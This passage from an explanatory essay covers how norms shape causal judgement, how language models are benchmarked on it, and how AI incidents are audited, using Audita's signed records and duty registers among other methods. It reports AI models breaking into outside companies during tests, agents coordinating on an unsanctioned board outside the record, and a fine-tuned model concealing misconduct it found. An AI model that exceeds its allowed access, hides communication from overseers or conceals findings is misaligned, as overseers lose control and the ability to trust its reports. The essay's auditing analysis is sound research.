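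A later benchmark, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), has the same problem. It replaced all the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard because the best models were scoring above 90% overall. Its new causal task reuses some stories from MoCa and adds questions about necessary and sufficient causes, such as whether the last drop of a chemical was necessary for a tank to overflow. The added questions can be answered without considering any norm.

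A more direct test would use pairs of new stories that differ only in whether an act was allowed. Researchers could ask people and models to rate the act as a cause in each version, then compare how much the rule change affected their ratings. If a model gave the professor a high rating in both versions, the present method would give it credit for the forbidden version, but the paired test would show that the rule had no effect on its ratings.

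### Models of 2026

The models tested on HCR-Bench date from 2023 to early 2025. The closest evidence on more recent models comes from *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on judgements of responsibility and blame instead of causes. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings a soldier should hit during an exercise. The platoon leader and the soldier know that workers are inside one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the workers are hurt. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

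Two psychology experts independently supplied the correct answers, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched them 58% of the time, so it often disagreed with their shared answer. This score can't be compared with the yes-or-no scores because each question had four possible answers. The correlation between Grok-4.3's ranking of the people in a story and the experts' ranking was 0.63.

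For five small models, Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity, just before it answered, whether somebody in the story had a duty to prevent the harm. The classifier was close to 90% accurate in three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. They then altered the activity to strengthen or weaken the signal of such a duty. In the middle and later layers of all five models, strengthening the signal tended to raise the ratings of responsibility and blame, and weakening it tended to lower them, more than random changes of the same size did.

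This is stronger evidence of sensitivity to norms than agreement with published answers, because the story stays the same and only the model's internal representation of the duty changes. But the largest of these models has eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the same signal affects judgements about causes. The studies of the mainframe showed that people treat blame and causation as related but not identical.

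Models may also respond to norms too strongly. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source models overestimated how wrong norm violations were, while most closed models gave ratings similar to people's. It also found that models predicted more punishment and intervention by observers than people did. If a broken rule affects causal judgements partly through blame, such models might exaggerate the rule-breaker's part in causing an outcome.

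Progress on other causal questions does not reliably predict how well models reproduce judgements that depend on norms. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that models do well at choosing a plausible cause in a short text. Their performance drops sharply when they have to grade how much several events contributed to an outcome in a longer account, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs.

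### How prompts and fine-tuning change the answers

Nie and colleagues gave models a persona, such as a liberal activist, before each story. Agreement with people on moral questions ranged from 18.5% with the worst persona to 37.1% with the best, but on causal questions it ranged only from 37.2% to 42.7%. Different ways of prompting did change how strongly a model favoured abnormal events as causes, so an overall score can stay about the same while the influence of norms on individual verdicts changes.

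Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can change the reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, and trained other copies on versions of the rules that GPT-5 mini had inverted. They then gave the models dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as one in which an auditor discovers that executives have intervened improperly. The original LLaMA model revealed the intervention, citing transparency. The copy trained on inverted rules reported that the investigation had found no issues, citing the risk to the company's reputation.

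Two of the researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which copy had produced them. Without special instructions, 85% of the reasons from LLaMA's norm-breaking copy appealed to self-interest, while the original model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. With a prompt in favour of honesty and fairness, all the sampled reasons from both models cited moral principles. A prompt with the opposite message made 85% of the original model's reasons self-interested. These percentages are approximate because each is based on about 20 responses. Unlike LLaMA's, Qwen's norm-breaking copy still gave mainly moral reasons when it had no special instructions.

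Nguyen and colleagues tested models' choices and justifications rather than their causal judgements, but the results raise a problem for HCR-Reasoner, which relies on a language model to judge whether each event violated a norm. In the pen story, a different answer about whether the professor violated a norm could change the verdict, even with the same story and algorithm. Researchers could measure this risk by asking the same model the five questions before and after fine-tuning, and under different prompts, then counting how often its answers about norms change.

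## How can an audit of an AI system use norms?

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson attributing the breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent company that tests models for Meta. The mistake had given the model internet access. Irregular answered that it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, in which Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds that OpenAI's earlier incident differed because the agent found its own way onto the internet.

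In an audit, someone entitled to an explanation compares what a system did with stated requirements. Headline writers attributed the incident to the model, while Meta's spokesperson attributed it to Irregular's mistake. Both explanations are consistent with the same facts, so an audit needs to state which requirement each one relies on.

### One breach and several possible duties

Let I be 1 if the test environment mistakenly gives the model internet access, A be 1 if the model attacks a system outside the test, and B be 1 if the attack succeeds. Then

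B = min(I, A)

This equation is the same as the one for the pen story. The outside company's security flaw was also necessary, and leaving it out is an example of the modeller's freedom. With or without the flaw, the equation gives no reason to pick Irregular's mistake over the model's attack, but a duty can provide one.

| Duty taken to apply | Who broke it |
|---|---|
| The tester must isolate the test environment | Irregular |
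| The model must attack only the systems in the test | The model |
| The developer must check the environment before the test | Meta, if it made no check |

If only the first duty applies, the necessity-sufficiency model rates Irregular's mistake as the greater cause, as it did the professor's act. If only the second applies, the AI model's attack is the greater cause, and if both apply, the two can be equal causes. The third duty adds Meta's omission, a cause that wasn't in the equation.

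Whether the second duty applied depends on the model's instructions about targets. In many such tests, the model is supposed to break into systems, so an investigator can't assume that the attack itself violated a rule.

### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't separate Irregular's mistake from the model's attack either. An event's degree of responsibility for the breach is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed before the breach depends on that event. Here k is 0 for both events, so each gets 1, whatever duties applied.

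Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew. Halpern illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

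Norms enter this calculation because, as Halpern notes, what someone should have known may matter more in law than what he knew. Suppose the model had evidence that made it 90% likely that its target was part of the test. Its degree of blame for breaking into a real company is then 0.1. If a careful agent would have noticed signs that made it 80% likely that the company was real, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.8, a figure that depends on how careful we think the model should have been.

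### From a signed record to a verdict

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe an auditing system that keeps causes and duties apart. It is meant for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors whose joint decisions cause harm. It works as follows:

1. Whoever sends a message signs it, cites the earlier messages it acts on, and states the effect it is meant to have. The system seals all messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
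2. The operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
3. The program discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, for example because somebody stopped the robot before it got there.
4. It applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages and grades the causes.
5. It runs the incident again without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
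6. It reports on each party under four headings from the law of negligence: which obligations applied (duty), whether the party violated any (breach), how far the outcome depended on the party (causation), and how serious the outcome was (harm).

The citations in the first step leave an investigator less to work out. By citing a message, the sender acknowledges acting because of it, so the program doesn't have to guess which messages influenced which.

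The third step handles cases like Billy's rock, which arrived after Suzy's had broken the bottle. The program discards his throw before considering any alternatives.

For the fourth step, let X be a minimal set of messages that forms a cause, and W the set of variables held at their actual values to show it. The grade is

1 / (size of X + size of W)

A party's grade is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. In the election won by 11 votes to 0, a minimal cause consists of six votes and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each supporter gets 1/6, as under Chockler and Halpern's formula. If two robots receive separate commands and either command is enough to cause an accident, the sender of each gets 1/2. Du and Chen stress that the grades are not shares and needn't add up to 1.

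### The halt that nobody sent

Omissions are difficult for an auditor because a log normally has no entry for a message that nobody sent. In one of Du and Chen's examples, a sensor records that a person has entered a robot's work area. A registered duty requires the supervisor to order a halt within a set time. The supervisor sends nothing, the robot carries on under an earlier command, and an accident follows. Let C be 1 if the robot has its command to move, H be 1 if the supervisor fails to send the required halt, and Y be 1 if the accident happens:

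Y = min(C, H)

Audita includes H in the model because its register of duties lists the halt as due. The accident depended on both C and H, so the supervisor and whoever issued the command each get a grade of 1. But only the supervisor broke a duty, so the report describes the other party as involved but not at fault.

Fearnley's method would leave out the command to move, since it was normal and permitted. Audita keeps every message that was sent and affected the outcome, and uses norms only to decide which omissions to include. For example, a hospital porter's failure to give medicine stays out of the model because nobody registers a duty for him to give it.

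The duty also determines the alternative to the omission. To test whether the omission mattered, Audita works out what a supervisor that obeyed the registered policy would have done with the same sensor readings, and inserts the resulting halt into the replay. If that halt comes too late to stop the robot, the omission doesn't count as a cause.

### Why a finding of fault requires a breach

Audita finds a party culpable only if the outcome depended on the party and the party broke a duty. Dependence alone would be an unfair test, because other people can create it. Suppose a spiteful clerk decides to shred the archive if and only if a colleague files her weekly report. The colleague files it, as she should, and the clerk shreds the archive. The archive would have survived if she hadn't filed the report, so her grade is 1, and the replay confirms it. But she isn't culpable, because she broke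 no duty.

Du and Chen ran 600 simulated incidents in which one party deliberately made the harm depend on a party that had followed every rule. The innocent party's grade rose to 1 in every incident, but Audita never classified that party as culpable. They also prove that nobody can make a rule-abiding party culpable by tampering with the record afterwards.

The proof requires that the program can check each duty using only the information a party received and the messages it sent or failed to send when required. This rules out a duty never to cause an accident, for the same reason that "don't cause problems" can't help decide who caused a problem. It also rules out a duty always to give the right answer, because the program would have to know the right answer.

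As a result, some harmful mistakes go unpunished. An agent may follow every procedure, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that causes an accident. No test of this kind can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong answer did harm, because this one belongs to both groups. Audita clears it, as the law of negligence would. The agent's developer would still want to know about the mistake, and can find it under causation.

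### What the experiments show

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models that solved mathematical word problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. The second test used simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. The table shows each method's average error, the total difference between the grades it gave and the correct ones.

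| Method | Word problems | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model names the culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Remove one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that was not given the correct answers to the word problems did slightly better, with an error of 0.159. But with the smallest of three language models, Audita had a higher error (0.111) than Shapley values (0.041), which divide responsibility by averaging each party's contribution.

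These comparisons favour Audita because the correct grades depend on duties, and a method with no information about duties can't be expected to reproduce those grades. For the robot accidents, Du and Chen calculated the correct grades with separate code but the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The perfect score therefore shows that Audita applies the definition correctly, but not that people or courts would accept the resulting verdicts.

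Taking duties into account also changed the number of causes. In 138 of the 145 failures on word problems, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure by doing its duty. (Du and Chen report 95–98% for each of three sets of problems, but their figures for one set, 43 out of 47, give 91%.) A method that names only one cause would miss another in nearly all of these failures.

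Two other results depend less on the definition. In 300 simulated accidents caused by an event in the environment, with no party involved, language models asked to name the culprit blamed somebody every time, although the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". Audita blamed nobody. In 74 other accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent a required halt. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the party that had failed to act among the candidates.

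The simulated accidents are based on 42 public records of robot accidents. In 11 of these, a required safeguard was missing, and another 7 involved an unexpected start-up during maintenance. None of the 42 had two causes that were each enough to cause the harm. If such accidents are also rare with AI agents, abnormal deflation, where people judge the rule-breaker to be the lesser cause, may seldom matter.

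Du and Chen also changed only the duties in each incident, keeping the causal facts fixed, and the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it. The dispute over Meta's model supports the same conclusion.

### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees rely on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly as it ran before, the parties influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals the keys used to sign those messages.

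To measure what happens when the second assumption fails, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record. Audita then missed responsibility amounting to 0.157 on average, though it didn't wrongly assign any to others. Real agents may also communicate outside the recorded channel. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. The exchanges took place during the July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators needed to see these exchanges most, but a record of authorised messages would have left them out.

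### Putting questions to the program

An investigator may also need to know why a program acted as it did. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, propose questioning a decision program much as a lawyer questions a witness. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The other car is signalling a right turn, so the self-driving car enters the junction, but the other car goes straight on and they collide.

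The self-driving car broke a traffic rule, but the law usually treats deliberate harm more severely than a mistake. The car might have been driving reasonably, it might have been reckless, or somebody might have designed it to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions about alternative situations distinguish these possibilities:

| Kind of car | Might a different signal have made it wait? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn? |
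|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Designed to crash | No | Yes |

A car designed to crash might wait in the second situation to tempt the other car into its path.

To answer such questions, Judson and colleagues translate the program's code into a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The investigator can ask whether the car "might" wait, meaning that it waits in at least one situation of a given kind, or whether it "would" wait, meaning that it waits in every such situation. She can therefore ask about a range of situations, such as every position of the other car within a certain distance, without simulating each one. She decides what to ask next and when she knows enough to judge.

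Audita tests whether the harm would have occurred without a command, whereas Judson and colleagues' method tests what the car would have decided. An auditor of Meta's model could use both, first establishing that the breach depended on the attack, then asking whether the model would still have attacked if its instructions had listed the permitted targets. If not, better instructions might prevent another breach. But the second method requires access to the program and much more computation than ordinary testing. Judson and colleagues demonstrated it on a car in simulated traffic, and a large language model would be far harder to translate into a formula that a solver can handle.

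The method also leaves the norms to the investigator, who decides which alternatives would reveal recklessness and what follows from the answers. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends the analysis of intention with numerical measures of how much control an agent had and how far it acted as if it intended the outcome. He suggests using them to determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

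### Responsibility under uncertainty

Braking may not stop a car on an icy road, so an investigator can't always say what would have happened if a driver had braked. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates responsibility from probabilities instead. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. If they brake, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

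The calculation compares four probabilities of a crash:

- If neither car brakes, it is 1.
- If only the second car brakes, it is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, it is 0.2.
- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car's failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. Its degree of responsibility is the average of the two increases:

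½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The same calculation gives the second car ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. The two degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk the cars could not have avoided. If both had braked and still crashed, neither would bear any responsibility.

These degrees are Shapley values, which divide up a fixed total, unlike Audita's grades. Gill and colleagues' results suggest that people don't think of causes this way. The formula also leaves out the rules of the road, so the first car would get 0.64 even if it had the right of way. An auditor would have to report the breach separately, as Audita does.

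Mu and Najib's method is more useful for deciding how agents should behave in future. They build degrees of responsibility into a logic, a formal language in which a designer can state that an agent's responsibility for a crash stays below a given limit. A computer can check such statements using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, though the check may take a long time. They also show how to find stable strategies for agents that weigh responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey.

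### Simulating what would have happened

Lara Kirfel, Robert MacCoun, Thomas Icard and Tobias Gerstenberg have discussed counterfactual world simulation models, which would reconstruct an accident from evidence such as video footage and simulate how it could have gone differently. An investigator could use such a simulation to find out whether a crash would still have happened if the driver had kept to the speed limit. She would still need a norm to justify changing the driver's speed in the simulation rather than the pedestrian's decision to go out that morning.

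It is also hard to build a simulator that gives reliable answers. *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that several models can fit the same observations perfectly and still give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. A model that has predicted well may therefore still be wrong about alternatives. The risk of error is greatest when the alternative is unlike anything in the data. For example, if an agent always breaks a rule, there is no data on what happens when it obeys.

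*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy for cases where a hidden disturbance affected the outcome. Suppose a boat steers straight ahead but a current carries it 3 metres to the right. The model, which doesn't account for the current, predicts that steering left would put the boat 4 metres to the left of where steering straight would. The method adds this predicted difference to the actual outcome, which puts the boat 1 metre to the left of its straight course. In four simulated environments, this raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. But the method can fail where a small change has an abrupt effect, as is often the case when a near miss becomes a collision.

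When no simulator is available, an investigator can estimate what an agent would have done from the behaviour of similar agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) points out that we can't make meaningful claims about this without a suitable comparison group. Even with many copies of one AI model as the group, if every copy skips a required check, as the payroll agent usually did, the comparison shows only that the agent would have skipped it again. To find out whether obeying the rule would have helped, the investigator needs an alternative based on the duty, such as Audita's missing halt.

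### Who writes the duties?

Du and Chen take the register of duties as given, but whoever writes it largely determines who can be at fault. If Meta wrote the register for its tests, it could include the tester's duty to isolate the environment and leave out its own duty to check. The verdict would then be one-sided even though the signatures and replays were all valid.

Writing the duties before an incident helps because nobody knows yet which verdict they will want. It helps less when a developer writes them, because the developer already knows what its role in any incident will be. Du and Chen suggest that the operator, the vendors and the insurer could jointly sign the record of messages, and the same parties could also sign the duties. The company that Meta's model broke into would still have had no say, because it wasn't a party to the test.

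No register of norms will anticipate everything. If the register doesn't limit the AI model's targets, Audita will report that the breach depended on the attack but that the AI model did nothing wrong. Audita will miss an unforeseen omission entirely, because an omission enters its formal model only if there was a duty to act. Audita can also assess conduct by what a reasonable agent would do, which might cover such gaps, but somebody has to turn that standard into a test that a program can apply to the party's messages. If a language model applies the test, the verdict may change with the prompt.

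### When an audit costs too much or cannot be repeated

Audita's search for causes takes about twice as long with each additional message it considers. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 messages and 62.1 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 messages would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. For an incident involving hundreds of agents, the search would first have to be narrowed to a few candidates. Norms will probably guide that choice too, with less scrutiny than the final verdict.

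Replays are also less conclusive for AI models that run on a company's servers, because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. Audita then has to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the proposed cause. If n is the number of replays of each kind, and α is the acceptable chance of reporting a false cause, the observed risk must fall by at least

set margin + 2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

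With α at 0.05 and 100 replays of each kind, the second term is about 0.30. If the harm occurs in only one in five replays with the cause present, removing the cause can lower the risk by at most 0.20, so Audita could not confirm the cause. With 1,000 replays of each kind, the term falls to about 0.09. Rare misbehaviour therefore takes many replays to audit. In Meta's case, the auditor would also need a copy of the outside company's system, since nobody should repeat the attack on the real one.

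Du and Chen's results show that Audita's accuracy depends heavily on replays. Du and Chen also tested a simplified version on 184 existing logs of failures by AI agents, where nobody could replay the runs. It identified the agent at fault in 40.8% of cases, while the three ways of asking a language model were right in 41.3% to 51.1% of cases.

### What the law requires of logs

An audit needs a record, and the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events so that people can trace and audit what the systems did. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Du and Chen are premature in describing this obligation as in force.

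Requiring logs doesn't ensure that they can support a verdict. Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs, designed for finding bugs, don't establish who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing. They mention a draft internet standard for agents' audit records that links each entry to the previous one and allows signatures, with a guide to how it meets the Act's logging rule. But the format doesn't record which earlier messages an agent was acting on, so an investigator would still have to infer that. Even a perfect log of events wouldn't contain the duties, and without those an auditor can't use it to show that a required halt was missing.

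### Should an audit share people's sense of what stands out?

Du and Chen note that people's judgements of responsibility can be affected by how prominent somebody seems, and say that a defensible audit "must not inherit" this tendency. They tested Audita by filling the log with harmless commands from an innocent party, and that party's grade stayed at zero. This result is desirable, but Audita's rivals were equally unaffected, so the test doesn't distinguish Audita from them.

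An audit can use norms without copying people's sensitivity to prominence. Of the three options for a designer, Audita uses the one that reports causes and breaches of norms separately. In the pen story, only the professor would be culpable, but the report would show that the shortage also depended on the assistant.

Participants in the pen experiments tended to deny that the assistant caused the problem, so readers of an audit may take "degree of responsibility: 1" as an accusation. Du and Chen often call the same number a party's causal involvement, which is a better label in a report for people outside the field.

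Their definition of culpability also allows a human error that they presumably want to exclude. They describe causation as whether the violation made a difference to the outcome. But under the formal definition, a party is culpable if it broke any applicable duty and the outcome depended on any of its messages, even if the broken duty had nothing to do with the harm. Audita would therefore find the agent that deleted the customer records culpable for the loss merely because it left off the ticket number, much as participants judged Mark by his missing green cap.

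Audita already has most of what it needs to avoid this. When a required halt is missing, it replays the incident with the duty fulfilled, but for a command it removes the whole message. It could instead replace the command with one that complies with the duty that was broken, and find the party culpable only if that would have reduced the risk of harm. The register would then have to specify what counts as compliance.
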